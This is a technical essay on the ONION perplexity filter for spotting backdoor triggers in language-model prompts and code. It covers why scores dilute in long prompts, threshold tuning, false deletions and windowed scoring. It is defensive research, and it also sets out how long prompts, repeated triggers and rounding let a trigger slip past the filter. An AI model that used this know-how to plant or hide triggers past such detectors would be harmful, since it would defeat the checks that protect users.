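Perplexity depends on the average surprisal per token, and one word affects an average over 10,000 tokens far less than an average over 20. A trigger's suspicion score therefore shrinks as the text around it grows, even if the trigger looks just as strange. Because of this effect, known as dilution, more computing power alone wouldn't make the filter work on long prompts.

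### The score as a function of length

Take a text of *n* tokens with an average surprisal of *L*. Its total surprisal is *nL* and its perplexity $p_0$ is $e^L$. Suppose the trigger is a single token and deleting it lowers the total by *g* nats. These *g* nats include the trigger's own surprisal and whatever it added to the surprisal of later words. The other *n* − 1 tokens then have an average surprisal of:

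$$\frac{nL - g}{n-1} = L - \frac{g-L}{n-1}$$

The exponential of this average is the perplexity without the trigger, so the suspicion score is:

$$f = p_0\left(1 - e^{-(g-L)/(n-1)}\right) \approx \frac{p_0\,(g-L)}{n}$$

The approximation on the right works for long texts, where the exponent is close to zero.

For "cf" in the earlier example "I really love cf this 3D movie", *n* is 7, *L* is 5 and *g* is 15. The formula gives 148 × (1 − $e^{-10/6}$), or 120, which matches the score in the earlier table.

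Long texts are usually easier to predict than a short sentence, because the model has more context. The next table therefore uses an average surprisal of 3 nats, or a perplexity of about 20. The trigger still accounts for 15 nats.

| Length (tokens) | Average surprisal without the trigger (nats) | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.37 | 9.4 |
| 200 | 2.940 | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | 2.9940 | 0.12 |
| 20,000 | 2.9994 | 0.012 |

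Beyond a few hundred tokens, making the text ten times longer cuts the score to a tenth. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that *L* and *g* stay the same at every length. In a very short text, the trigger raises the average. If the other words averaged 3 nats at every length instead, the first score would be 16.5, but the rest would hardly change.

For a trigger of *k* tokens, *g* − *L* becomes *g* − *kL* and *n* − 1 becomes *n* − *k*. A long prompt dilutes a long trigger in the same way, and the trigger's extra tokens raise the score only if they account for more surprisal than average.

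### Why a threshold tuned on sentences fails

The triggers in Qi and colleagues' example film-review sentences score between 87 and 211, so a threshold of 50 would catch all of them. But in a text with a perplexity of 20, no word can score more than 20, because the score is the text's perplexity minus another positive number. With a threshold of 50, the filter would remove nothing from such a text, whatever its length.

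A lower threshold lets the filter catch the trigger in longer texts, but there is still a length limit. With a threshold of 10, which Chen and colleagues used in their tests, the filter would catch the trigger in the table only in texts of up to 18 tokens. With a threshold of 1, the limit would be about 235 tokens.

The score also depends on the kind of text, because it is proportional to $p_0$. If the 2,000-token text averaged 5 nats of surprisal per token instead of 3, the same trigger would score 0.74 instead of 0.12. A trigger in predictable text, such as repetitive code, can therefore score much lower than an equally surprising trigger in unusual prose.

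A chat service may receive a 20-token question and a 20,000-token prompt from the same user, and the trigger's score would be about 780 times higher in the short question. A threshold low enough for the long prompt would be practically zero for the short one, so tuning the threshold on long prompts would help only if all prompts had similar lengths.

A threshold of 0 avoids this problem, because dilution changes the size of a score but not its sign. At this setting, the filter deletes a one-token word whenever *g* is greater than *L*, regardless of the prompt's length. This is the default in OpenBackdoor, a toolkit for testing backdoor attacks and defences, according to its *Defender* documentation page. But the filter also deletes every harmless word with a positive score, and a long prompt can have many of them.

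### Undoing the average

Dilution by itself destroys no information. The filter can recover *g* exactly from the two perplexities by turning each average back into a total:

$$g = n\ln p_0 - (n-1)\ln p_i$$

In the 2,000-token example, removing the trigger lowers the total surprisal from 6,000 to 5,985 nats. This drop of 15 nats is the same as in the 20-token text. A filter that compared total log-likelihoods, which are the negatives of the total surprisals, could use one threshold in nats for prompts of any length.

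Multiplying the suspicion score by *n* has almost the same effect as comparing totals, though it is less exact for short texts. The four scores in the table become 188, 235, 240 and 241. They still depend on $p_0$, so scores from predictable and unpredictable texts aren't comparable.

If every word is one token, the word with the largest *g* has the largest suspicion score whether the prompt has 20 tokens or 20,000, so the order of the scores within a single prompt doesn't need correcting for dilution. Dilution only matters when the filter compares the scores with a fixed threshold.

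Replacing perplexity with average surprisal (cross-entropy) removes the factor $p_0$ but not the division by length. *Two-in-One* (2023) used this version of ONION against an attack on translation and summarisation models. It averaged the word scores for each text, then discarded texts whose average was above a threshold. On translation data, a low threshold removed 97.1% of the malicious texts but also about 95% of the clean ones. This attack didn't rely on inserting one strange word into a long prompt, so the result is weak evidence about dilution. It does show that changing the unit of the score can't separate two kinds of text that the scoring model rates as equally fluent.

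### What averages hide in other long texts

Researchers met a similar problem when they used perplexity to judge how well language models handle long documents. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity on short texts predicts well how a model will do on short tasks. The link is much weaker for long texts, and several studies found no link between a model's perplexity and its understanding of the text.

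Averaging is a large part of the reason, as Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*. One of their tests asked models to find a number in a long prompt and repeat it in a sentence. Most of the sentence was a set phrase that a model could predict from nearby text, and only the number depended on the distant text. Perplexity on the number closely tracked the models' accuracy, but perplexity on the other tokens, which made up most of the average, was almost unrelated to it.

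Fang and colleagues therefore proposed LongPPL, which calculates perplexity over only a few important tokens. To find them, an evaluator model predicts each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only a short part of it, such as the last 64 tokens. LongPPL keeps a token if the full text makes it much easier to predict and the model gives it a reasonably high probability with the full text. Across a range of models, LongPPL on government reports had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, while ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with those scores.

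LongPPL loses its advantage over ordinary perplexity on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing out the reasoning behind an answer and found a correlation of 0.82 for ordinary perplexity, against 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL. This fits the idea that averaging is mainly a problem in long texts.

LongPPL can't replace perplexity in the filter because it discards tokens that remain hard to predict even with the full text, and a rare trigger is usually one of them. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) recommends the median and 95th percentile of surprisal, partly because a few very surprising tokens can dominate an average. But one trigger among 2,000 tokens is only 0.05% of the text, so deleting it would barely change either figure. The filter needs a separate number for each word, which *g* provides.

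In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied models copying strings of zeros and ones. They proved, for a broad class of language models, that if a model can confidently copy every prefix of an infinite sequence, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly with almost no effect on its average surprisal. The proof assumes that a single token's surprisal has an upper limit, so one wrong token barely changes the average when there are enough correct ones.

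Veličković and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, on strings of zeros and on the same strings with a 1 at the end. As the strings grew longer, the model became very unlikely to copy the final 1, but the average surprisals of the two strings moved closer together. The measurements were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted that the string would end early. They accept that averaging explains most of this result but argue that perplexity has other faults.

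### Small changes in thousands of later words

Comparing total surprisal undoes the averaging, but the total also includes every small change that a deletion causes in the rest of the prompt. The scoring model reads from left to right, so deleting a word can change the surprisal of any token after it but not of those before it. Some of these changes occur because the word is missing from the context, and others because every later token moves one position earlier, which matters for a model like GPT-2 that learned a separate vector for each position.

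The changes could add up to something as large as the trigger's 15 nats. Suppose 10,000 tokens follow the deleted word.

- If the changes are independent and typically about 0.05 nats in either direction, most of them cancel. The total typically varies by 0.05 × √10,000, or 5 nats.
- If every change is only 0.001 nats but they all go in the same direction, they add up to 10 nats.

In both cases, a harmless word could look much more suspicious than it is, and a trigger could look less suspicious than it is. The sizes of the changes here are assumptions, but some indirect evidence exists about the real sizes.

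Fang and colleagues measured how much distant text helps a model predict each token of the government reports. For most tokens, having the full text instead of a short stretch raised the log-probability by less than 0.5 nats, and fewer than 10% gained more than 2 nats. If thousands of distant words together make so little difference to most tokens, a single one should normally make far less. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama 2, which can read only 4,096 tokens at once, had a perplexity comparable to that of models with much longer context windows, and suggests that perplexity mainly reflects nearby text.

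In the copying test, the changed symbol's largest effect on the model's predictions also shrank as the strings grew longer. This is encouraging, but a string of zeros is very different from a chat prompt. A smaller change per token also doesn't guarantee a smaller total change, because longer strings have more tokens. None of these measurements is precise enough to rule out a steady shift of 0.001 nats.

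The amount of noise also depends on how many tokens follow the trigger. A trigger at the end of a prompt has few tokens after it, while one in a web page near the start of a long conversation has thousands. The useful part of the signal probably comes from the trigger and the words just after it, so scoring short windows could leave out most of the noise.

### Rounding errors

A heavily diluted score can be smaller than the rounding error in the computer's arithmetic. Many AI systems use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart. In the 2,000-token example, deleting the trigger lowers the average surprisal from 3 to 2.994, which bfloat16 rounds back to 3. The score is then exactly 0, so the filter keeps the trigger even with a threshold of 0.

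Calculating the average with 32-bit numbers fixes this, because neighboring values are less than a millionth apart in this range. Even at 20,000 tokens, the change of 0.0006 nats is then easy to see.

However, greater precision in later steps can't remove earlier rounding errors. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, and the software converts these scores into probabilities. If the model stores the scores in bfloat16, those between 8 and 16 are rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.0625, which adds a typical error of about 0.018 nats to each surprisal. With 20,000 tokens after the deleted word, the difference between the two totals would typically be off by 3 or 4 nats if the errors are independent. A 15-nat trigger would still stand out, but a weaker one might not. These figures follow from the number format and have not been checked against a running filter.

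### Repeated triggers

A trigger that appears several times in a prompt can become predictable. Language models predict each word from the text before it, so a strange word usually gets a higher probability the second time it appears. Chat prompts may contain this kind of repetition, since a log may have the same string on hundreds of lines or an attacker may insert the trigger many times.

Suppose the first copy of "cf" has a surprisal of 12 nats and each copy adds a total of 3 nats to the surprisal of the words after it. With one copy, *g* is 12 + 3 = 15 nats. A second copy, far from the first, has a surprisal of only 4 nats because the model has already seen the word.

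Deleting the second copy removes 4 + 3 = 7 nats. Deleting the first removes 15 nats, but the remaining copy is then the word's first occurrence, so its surprisal rises from 4 to 12 and the net reduction is again 7 nats. With an average surprisal of 3 nats, *g* − *L* falls from 12 to 4, so each copy's suspicion score is a third of a single copy's.

More copies make the problem worse. If a third copy has a surprisal of 2 nats, deleting any one of the three removes only 5 nats. Once *g* falls below *L*, the score becomes negative and even a threshold of 0 leaves every copy in place. Multiplying by the length doesn't help, because the deletion removes very little surprisal. Deleting all three copies together would remove the full 27 nats, but the standard procedure deletes only one word at a time.

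The numbers in this example are illustrative, but the effect is real. In Fang and colleagues' number-finding test, the long prompt contained the answer. Seeing the whole prompt instead of a short stretch of it raised the model's log-probability for most answer tokens by more than 2 nats, which makes them at least seven times as likely. However, the question specified which number to repeat. A trigger inserted at random has no such cue, so its surprisal may fall by less.

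A repeated trigger phrase is easier for the model to predict than a single repeated trigger word. After "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" has appeared once, a later "Servius" strongly suggests that the other two words will follow. The first word of a repeated phrase may therefore remain fairly surprising while the others become easy to predict.

### Conflicting results on film reviews

The study by Li, Wu and colleagues that also timed the filter has the clearest test of dilution in real documents. They compared ONION with their own defence, AttDef, which looks for the words that contribute most to the classifier's decision. The table shows how far ONION lowered the attack success rate, in percentage points, averaged over three kinds of trigger word and a trigger sentence.

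| Dataset | Average length (words) | Fall for rare trigger words | Average fall for all attacks | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 19 | 71.34 | 44.86 | 2.85 |
| AG News | 38 | 62.81 | 68.90 | 2.60 |
| IMDB | 231 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

ONION had almost no effect on IMDB reviews. Li, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the length of the reviews, because removing one word from a long document hardly changes its perplexity.

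Li, Mekala and colleagues got the opposite result in *BFClass*. With BERT and IMDb reviews, ONION cut the attack success rate from 94.89% to 18.34%. A classifier trained only on clean data also mislabelled 16.98% of the trigger-bearing reviews as the attacker wanted, so ONION removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. The gap was larger on the much shorter SST-2 sentences, where the attack success rate was 19.35% after filtering and the clean classifier's rate was 9.21%.

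The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the gap.

In *BFClass*, BERT had a window of 64 tokens, so it probably processed only the start of each review. This would explain why its accuracy on clean reviews was about 85%, compared with 94% in the AttDef study. Nearly all the triggers must have been within the window, since the attack could not otherwise have succeeded 95% of the time.

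ONION's running times suggest that it scored whole reviews, not just those 64 tokens. It took 42 times as long for an IMDb review as for an SST-2 sentence, and an excerpt of about 50 words should have taken at most seven times as long. Scoring whole reviews dilutes the trigger's effect more. With the same assumptions as before, a trigger would score about 0.8 in a full review of 300 tokens and 3.5 in a 64-token excerpt. The classifier's small window may still have helped, because wrongly deleting a word that the classifier doesn't read can't change its answer.

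Li, Wu and colleagues inserted five triggers into each IMDB review. *BFClass* used sets of five trigger words, such as "young", "wrong", "actors", "director" and "something", but apparently put only one into each review, so a trigger had fewer chances to survive.

This can't account for the whole difference. In tests on tweets by Li, Wu and colleagues, ONION lowered attack success by 87 points with one rare-word trigger and by 63 with three. If the filter had even a 50% chance of catching each of the five triggers in an IMDB review, independently of the others, it would have removed all five from about 3% of the reviews. Attack success fell by 0.18 points, which suggests that the filter caught far fewer than half of the triggers.

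The threshold is the most likely explanation. Li, Wu and colleagues say they chose the lowest threshold that reduced accuracy on clean validation texts by no more than two points. On IMDb, ONION lowered accuracy by only 0.33 points, so they should have had room to lower the threshold further. In *BFClass*, where the threshold was also tuned on clean texts, ONION lowered accuracy on IMDb by 4.58 points, so it was evidently deleting many more words.

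Li, Wu and colleagues may have tried thresholds that were too far apart, which would explain why the filter was almost inactive. They don't list the values they tried, so this is a guess. OpenBackdoor describes the threshold as a whole number, and Roh and colleagues give ONION's range as −100 to 0, probably with the sign reversed. If Li, Wu and colleagues tried only whole numbers, a threshold of 1 would have missed most triggers in a 300-token review, while a threshold of 0 might have reduced accuracy too much.

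The results of Yang and colleagues support this reading, since only 7.7% of their one-word attacks got past ONION on IMDB reviews with a threshold tuned for that dataset. The figures in *BFClass* need a little more caution because, in a further test with another classifier, the paper reports exactly the same accuracy and attack success rate for ONION and a different defence, which looks like a copying error.

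At around 230 words, dilution seems to be a problem only if the threshold is badly chosen. In a 20,000-token prompt, the trigger's score would be about 65 times smaller than in a 300-token review, so the threshold would have to be proportionally smaller.

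## How many harmless words does the filter delete from a long prompt?

Rescaling the threshold for prompt length lets the filter detect a trigger in a long prompt again, but it also makes the filter more likely to flag each of the thousands of ordinary words. Even if the rescaling corrects perfectly for dilution, the number of false alarms grows with prompt length because each added word is another one the filter could wrongly flag.

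### From one sentence to 10,000 words

On clean SST-2 sentences of about 19 words, the filter deleted 0.63 words on average, or 3.3%. At that rate, it would delete about 330 words from a 10,000-word prompt.

This estimate extrapolates from film reviews, so the real number could be higher or lower. Repeated names should cause fewer false alarms in a long prompt because they become easier to predict after the first mention, but code and logs should cause more because they contain more odd strings than reviews do. The estimate also assumes the threshold is as strict in the long prompt as it was in the short sentence.

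| Share of harmless words deleted | Deletions in 1,000 words | In 10,000 words | In 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 33 | 330 | 3,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The filter needs an error rate below 1 in 10,000 words to delete, on average, fewer than one harmless word from a 10,000-word prompt. Its error rate on SST-2 is about 330 times that.

The filter's mistakes would probably cluster. If every word had the same independent 3.3% chance of deletion, about 53% of the SST-2 sentences would have stayed intact, but Qi and colleagues report that 71% did. The 8% of sentences that lost three or more words accounted for over half of the deletions. In a chat prompt, the filter might delete nothing from pages of prose but dozens of words from a single log.

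### Missing the trigger or losing ordinary words

The trigger in the earlier example accounts for 15 nats in a text with an average surprisal of 3 nats. If the text has 20 tokens, the trigger scores 9.4, so a threshold of 5 catches it. In such a text, that threshold deletes any one-token word whose removal lowers the total surprisal by more than about 8.4 nats.

In a text of 10,000 tokens, the trigger scores 0.024, so a threshold of 5 misses it. Lowering the threshold to 0.011 restores the cutoff of 8.4 nats. The filter then deletes the trigger, but also every ordinary word above the cutoff, which means hundreds of words if the SST-2 rate holds.

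Triggers don't always score well above ordinary words, so a higher cutoff can't spare every harmless word without missing some triggers. In Qi and colleagues' examples, the trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in one review and the harmless word "soccer" scored 86.90 in another. A fixed cutoff low enough to catch "mb" would also delete "soccer". Measuring the drop in total surprisal instead might separate the two words, because a word's perplexity score depends on the sentence around it.

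### Calibrating the threshold

A cutoff in nats means the same thing at every length, but it doesn't adjust for the number of words. A longer clean text is likely to have a higher maximum word score, and the cutoff has to be above the expected maximum to avoid false alarms.

Suppose that 1 in 30 ordinary words exceeds 8.4 nats, and that raising the cutoff by 2.5 nats reduces this share to a tenth. The cutoff that allows an average of one false deletion in a text of *n* words is then:

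$$c(n) = 8.4 + 2.5\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{n}{30}\right)$$

| Length (words) | Cutoff (nats) | Does the filter catch a 15-nat trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.4 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12.2 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 14.7 | Barely |
| 100,000 | 17.2 | No |

Under these assumptions, the filter misses the trigger in prompts longer than about 13,000 words. This length depends heavily on how quickly high scores become rare. If the share of words with high scores fell to a tenth every 3 nats instead of every 2.5, the cutoff for 10,000 words would be 16 nats, and the filter would miss the trigger at that length.

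The user can avoid such assumptions by scoring a set of clean prompts, recording the highest word score in each, and choosing a threshold that only 5% of these maxima exceed. The clean prompts must be about as long as the real ones. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calibrates a different kind of detector on 50 clean prompts, aiming to falsely flag 5% of prompts, and checks the result on 50 others. With so few prompts, a 5% threshold depends on the two or three highest scores. A 5% rate per prompt is also demanding for a word filter, because with prompts of 10,000 words it allows only about five false alarms per million words.

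The right threshold also depends on the type of text. A threshold tuned on letters would probably be too low for server logs, while one tuned on logs could miss a trigger in a letter. A single prompt may contain both, so the filter would need to divide it into parts and use a different threshold for each. The software that assembles the prompt has a record of which parts came from a search system or another program, but not of what users pasted into their own messages.

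### Deleting a fixed number of words

Another way to limit the damage is to delete only the few highest-scoring words. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Semantic Consensus Decoding* on prompts that ask a model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They compared two sets of tasks, VerilogEval and ResBench, and the ResBench prompts are much shorter. The figures are averages over three models and three kinds of trigger.

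| Tasks | Attack success without a filter (%) | After deleting one token (%) | After deleting five tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval (longer prompts) | 89 | 80 | 60 |
| ResBench (shorter prompts) | 93 | 56 | 12 |

The filter probably misses triggers more often in long prompts because they have more ordinary words that can outrank the trigger. Yang, Hu and colleagues instead explain that a trigger makes up a larger share of a short prompt and so stands out more. That can't be the reason, because dilution doesn't change the order of the scores within a prompt. One attack inserted "cf" three times, so five deletions were enough to remove every copy. The attack still worked in 29% to 47% of VerilogEval prompts, which suggests that the filter often used some of its five deletions on ordinary words.

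The deletions also made the answers worse. On VerilogEval, the share of tasks that the backdoored models solved at the first attempt was 5.3 to 6.4 percentage points lower with the filter than without it. This is a fairer comparison than with models that had no backdoor, where the difference was 2.1 to 5.8 points. Five deletions per prompt are few compared with the 330 estimated for 10,000 words, but a short hardware specification has less text to spare.

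### Which ordinary words score high?

The words that ONION wrongly deleted from film reviews were mostly rare. Their average frequency rank in GPT-2's training text was about 637,000, compared with 148,000 for all words in SST-2. One of the deleted words was "Jagger", which had a score of 85.85.

Chat prompts contain many harmless words that are hard to predict, such as surnames, product names, variable names, web addresses and typos. Phrases in French or Hindi are also hard to predict for a scoring model trained mostly on English. Many of these words split into several tokens, so deleting one can remove a lot of surprisal.

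A better scoring model would handle some of these words, but it can't predict a random string. The version-control program Git labels each saved change with 40 characters, each with 16 possible values. If the characters are effectively random, the label's first appearance has an average surprisal of at least 40 × ln 16, or 111 nats, under any model. That is more than seven times what the example trigger accounts for. If the label splits into 25 tokens and the filter subtracts the average surprisal of 3 nats for each, 36 nats remain, compared with 12 for the trigger.

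### What deletion does to a prompt

Removing one word from a film review usually doesn't change whether the review is positive or negative, but a chat model often needs the exact wording of a prompt. Yang, Hu and colleagues give the example of a hardware specification, where losing "8-bit" or "synchronous" could produce a different circuit.

A single token can decide whether a program is secure. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, describe a program that sets up an encrypted connection with SSLv2, an insecure protocol. The correct repair changes the setting to SSLv23, while a backdoored model suggests SSLv3, which is also insecure. If a filter deleted the protocol name before the model read the program, the model could not see the original fault. Deleting a variable name or a bracket could also leave code that doesn't run, and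 the model might then report an error the user never made.

Deleting a word also damages other text that has to be exact. An invoice missing one of its amounts gives the wrong total, and a quotation missing a word is no longer accurate. If the filter removes the surname from "Don't share this with Kowalczyk", the instruction becomes "Don't share this with". Unless the software reports the deletion, the user sees a strange answer with no explanation.

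### Flagging the prompt instead

The filter could leave the prompt intact and flag it for review. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* uses ONION this way, treating a large change in perplexity after a deletion as a sign that the whole input is poisoned. A false alarm then causes a delay or a second check instead of deleting part of the user's text, and a prompt with ten suspicious words needs only one review.

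Long prompts are still more likely to be flagged by mistake, however. With a per-word error rate of 1 in 10,000, about 63% of clean 10,000-word prompts would contain at least one false alarm. *BadJudge* (2025) used ONION to flag inputs to models that grade other models' answers. ONION flagged 93.75% of the inputs with a rare-word trigger, but also 82.5% of the inputs without one.

If a service receives a million long prompts a day and ten contain a trigger, even a 5% false-alarm rate means reviewers have to find those ten among 50,000 harmless prompts. People couldn't read that many, so a program would have to do most of the checking. It could compare the served model's answers with and without the suspicious words, as Wang and colleagues did in their test of ONION.

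A defence can also combine flagging with deletion. AttDef, by Li, Wu and colleagues, first uses a separate model to flag inputs that look poisoned, then masks words only in those. On SST-2 this step reduced the average loss of clean accuracy from 7.39 to 1.77 points, but it made the defence slightly weaker, lowering attack success by 51 points instead of 57. The separate model flags the whole input if even one token looks out of place, so it would have many more chances to flag a long prompt wrongly.

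### ONION on source code

In code, the scores can point in the wrong direction altogether. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, looked for poisoned examples in the training data of code models. They first tried ONION's rule with a threshold of 0 on a program that contained this trigger:

`if (exp(0.94) >= 11) print("exception");`

The condition is never true, so the statement does nothing. Ordinary tokens such as "static" and "uint8_t" scored above 0, while every token of the trigger scored below 0. The filter would have deleted harmless code and left the trigger intact. As with the trigger sentences in film reviews, deleting one part of the trigger probably makes the rest harder to predict.

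Sun, Chen and colleagues then tested ONION on four tasks with five kinds of poisoning. On average, it flagged 63% to 80% of clean code snippets, depending on the task, but detected only 25% to 43% of the poisoned ones. These are percentages of snippets flagged, not of words deleted.

Another comparison on code, *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (Ghannoum and Ghafari, 2025), reports conflicting accuracy figures for ONION. Ghannoum and Ghafari tested ONION against their own detector, CodeGarrison, on a dataset that was half clean and half poisoned. The attacks mostly renamed variables and functions instead of inserting words. One passage gives ONION's accuracy as 41.9% to 54.0%, about chance level, and CodeGarrison's as 90.3% to 95.5%. The introduction and results table give ONION 89.3% to 91.1% on the same attacks. The lower figures fit the results of Sun, Chen and colleagues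 better, but the paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is weak evidence either way.

### Adding up scores across many texts

Sun, Chen and colleagues found a way to reduce the false alarms by scoring a whole dataset together. Their method, KillBadCode, has four steps:

1. Train a small language model on clean code. It predicts each token from only the three tokens before it.
2. Delete each token of every snippet in turn and record how far the average surprisal falls. Ignore deletions that raise it.
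3. Add up the falls for each distinct token across all the snippets.
4. Treat the tokens with the largest totals as triggers, and discard every snippet that contains one. Ten tokens were enough in their tests.

In one snippet, the harmless token "hex" had a larger effect than the trigger "rb", although "rb" had a much larger total effect across the whole dataset.

KillBadCode found 100% of the poisoned snippets in all 20 tests. Its reported average false-positive rate was 8.30%, but the published rates for the individual tests average about 6.8%. When attackers chose triggers that fitted the code better, it still found about 95% of the poisoned snippets. Changing the tokenizer, the software that splits code into tokens, had a much larger effect, reducing the average share found from 100% to 8% on one task.

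Adding up the scores works because the attacker has to repeat the trigger for the model to learn it. Sun, Chen and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training examples, or about 220 snippets in their smallest dataset. A harmless token may score high in one snippet by chance, but seldom in hundreds.

A single prompt may contain the trigger only once, so there may be no repeated scores to add up. Several copies in one prompt wouldn't help much either, because each copy after the first is easier for the scoring model to predict. KillBadCode avoids this problem by scoring each snippet separately, so copies in other snippets don't make the trigger easier to predict.

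A chat service could apply the same idea to its traffic by adding up each word's scores over all the prompts it receives in a day. This might expose a trigger that an attacker places on many web pages or uses from many accounts. The first few attacks would succeed before the total grew large enough to notice, and a trigger used only once would never stand out. The name of a newly released product could also get a high total, since thousands of users might start typing a word that the scoring model has never seen.

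## Does scoring the prompt in short windows restore the signal and cut the cost?

The filter needs a lot of compute and produces diluted scores because it compares whole prompts. If it compares short windows of text instead, each test takes little compute and each word has more effect on the score. False alarms are harder to fix than these two problems, because the filter still has to test just as many words.

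The filter can delete words inside each window, rescore only the few words after a deletion, or skip the deletions and look for windows with a high average surprisal.

### Deleting words inside each window

The simplest change is to split the prompt into consecutive windows of *w* tokens, run ONION on each window as if it were a complete text, and rejoin the filtered windows. A start marker before each window lets the scoring model give its first token a probability.

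Assume again that each word is one token. The first pass over a window covers *w* + 1 tokens, including the start marker, and each of the *w* deletions needs a pass over *w* tokens. A prompt of *n* words has *n*/*w* windows, so the total is:

$$\frac{n}{w}\,(w^2 + w + 1) \approx n(w+1)$$

With 10,000 words and windows of 40, the scoring model processes about 410,000 tokens instead of 100 million. A GPU that needed over seven minutes for the full method would need about one second. Computation grows in proportion to the prompt's length, so a scoring model the size of GPT-2 adds about 7% to the computation a 70-billion-parameter model needs to read a prompt of any length. The windows also fit within GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens.

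The signal also recovers, because dilution now depends on the length of the window. If the average surprisal is 3 nats per token and the trigger accounts for 15 nats, its suspicion score is 5.3 in a 40-token window, compared with 0.024 in the whole prompt.

A filter that compares total surprisal doesn't need windows for this, since deleting the trigger removes 15 nats at any length. Windows would still help by limiting the effect of a deletion to at most 39 later tokens, so a steady shift of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.04 nats instead of 10. Also, if the prompt contains several copies of the trigger in different windows, the scoring model can't use one copy to predict the next, so each keeps its full effect.

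### Rescoring only the next few words

Deleting a word usually affects the words just after it most. The filter can therefore keep the whole prompt as context and limit the rescoring instead:

1. Run the scoring model over the prompt once and record the surprisal of every token.
2. Delete a word and recalculate the surprisal of only the next *h* tokens.
3. Add the deleted word's own surprisal to the total fall in surprisal over those *h* tokens.

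If $s_j'$ is the surprisal of token *j* after the deletion of word *i*, the score is:

$$g_i \approx s_i + \sum_{j=i+1}^{i+h}\left(s_j - s_j'\right)$$

In "I really love cf this 3D movie", "cf" had a surprisal of 12 nats, and deleting it lowered the surprisal of "this" by 2 nats and of "3D" by 1. Rescoring only "this" gives a score of 14 nats, and rescoring "3D" as well gives the full 15. The score is a sum in nats, so dilution doesn't affect it.

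With prefix caching, the scoring model doesn't reprocess the text before the deleted word. The first of the *h* tokens needs no extra computation, because the model's prediction after "love" already included a probability for "this" as well as "cf". Each deletion then requires scoring *h* − 1 more tokens, for a total of *nh* including the first pass. For 10,000 words and *h* = 10, that is 100,000 tokens. Attention computation still grows with the square of the prompt's length, because each rescored token attends to all the text before it.

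Without caching, the filter can score each word in a short window that moves with it. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) uses a moving window to evaluate models on long documents, predicting each token from the previous *K* tokens. The filter would need two short passes per word, one with the word and one without. With 40 tokens before the word and 10 after it, the filter would process about a million tokens for the 10,000-word prompt.

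KillBadCode, the method for finding poisoned code, limits the rescoring automatically. Its small language model predicts each token from the three before it, so a deletion can't change the surprisal of more than three later tokens. On one set of poisoned programs, Sun and colleagues compared it with two larger models that read much more of the program at once:

| Scoring model | Clean programs wrongly flagged (%) | Poisoned programs found (%) | Time |
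|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token context | 3.81 | 100 | 20 minutes |
| CodeBERT | 65.24 | 59.87 | 6 hours 33 minutes |
| CodeLlama | 92.87 | 100 | 21 hours 18 minutes |

KillBadCode attributes this to the larger models' ability to use the rest of the program to make up for one strange token, so the token disturbs their predictions less. This is encouraging for short-range scoring. But the models also differed in training, as the small one had seen only clean code. KillBadCode also adds up scores across a whole dataset, which a filter can't do with a single prompt.

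### One pass without deletions

In the method that takes the least compute, the scoring model reads the prompt once, without deleting anything. The software then averages the surprisals in each window, and the filter flags the prompt if the highest average is above a threshold. With a window of one token, each average is that token's surprisal, so the filter looks for the most surprising token in the prompt.

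Here the windows affect only the averaging. The scoring model can still use the whole prompt to predict each token, if the prompt fits in its context window.

| Method | Tokens processed | For 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Full leave-one-out deletion | *n*² | 100 million |
| Deletion inside windows (*w* = 40) | *n*(*w* + 1) | 410,000 |
| Deletion, rescoring the next *h* tokens (*h* = 10) | *nh* | 100,000 |
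| Single pass | *n* | 10,000 |

### Missing context and window edges

Deleting words inside separate windows makes repeated triggers easier to catch, but it also makes the filter more likely to delete harmless words that repeat, because the scoring model has no context from the rest of the prompt. Suppose the surname "Kowalczyk" appears in 30 windows of a conversation. If the model scored the whole conversation at once, the name would become predictable after a few uses. In separate windows, it is as surprising the thirtieth time as the first, so the filter could delete it from any of them. Variable names in code and identifiers in logs have the same problem.

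Models generally predict text worse when they have less context. *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022) found that perplexity fell steadily as the models could use more of the preceding text. Predictions are worst at the start of a window, where a token has almost nothing before it. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) calls this the "early token curse". The first word of a window is often hard to predict even if it is ordinary, so its score is a poor guide to whether it is a trigger.

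A trigger at the end of a window scores lower because the words it would have disturbed are in the next window. In the example, it would lose the 3 nats it adds to later words, and its score would fall from 5.3 to 4.1. A boundary can also split a word of several tokens and leave a fragment that looks strange on its own, so the software should cut only between words.

Overlapping windows reduce these edge effects. The filter could use windows of 80 tokens, start a new one every 40 tokens, and test only the middle 40 words of each. Every tested word would then have at least 20 words on each side, except near the start and end of the prompt. This takes about 820,000 token evaluations for 10,000 words, twice as many as separate windows of 40. If the filter instead tested each word in two windows and kept the higher score, harmless words would have two chances to cross the threshold.

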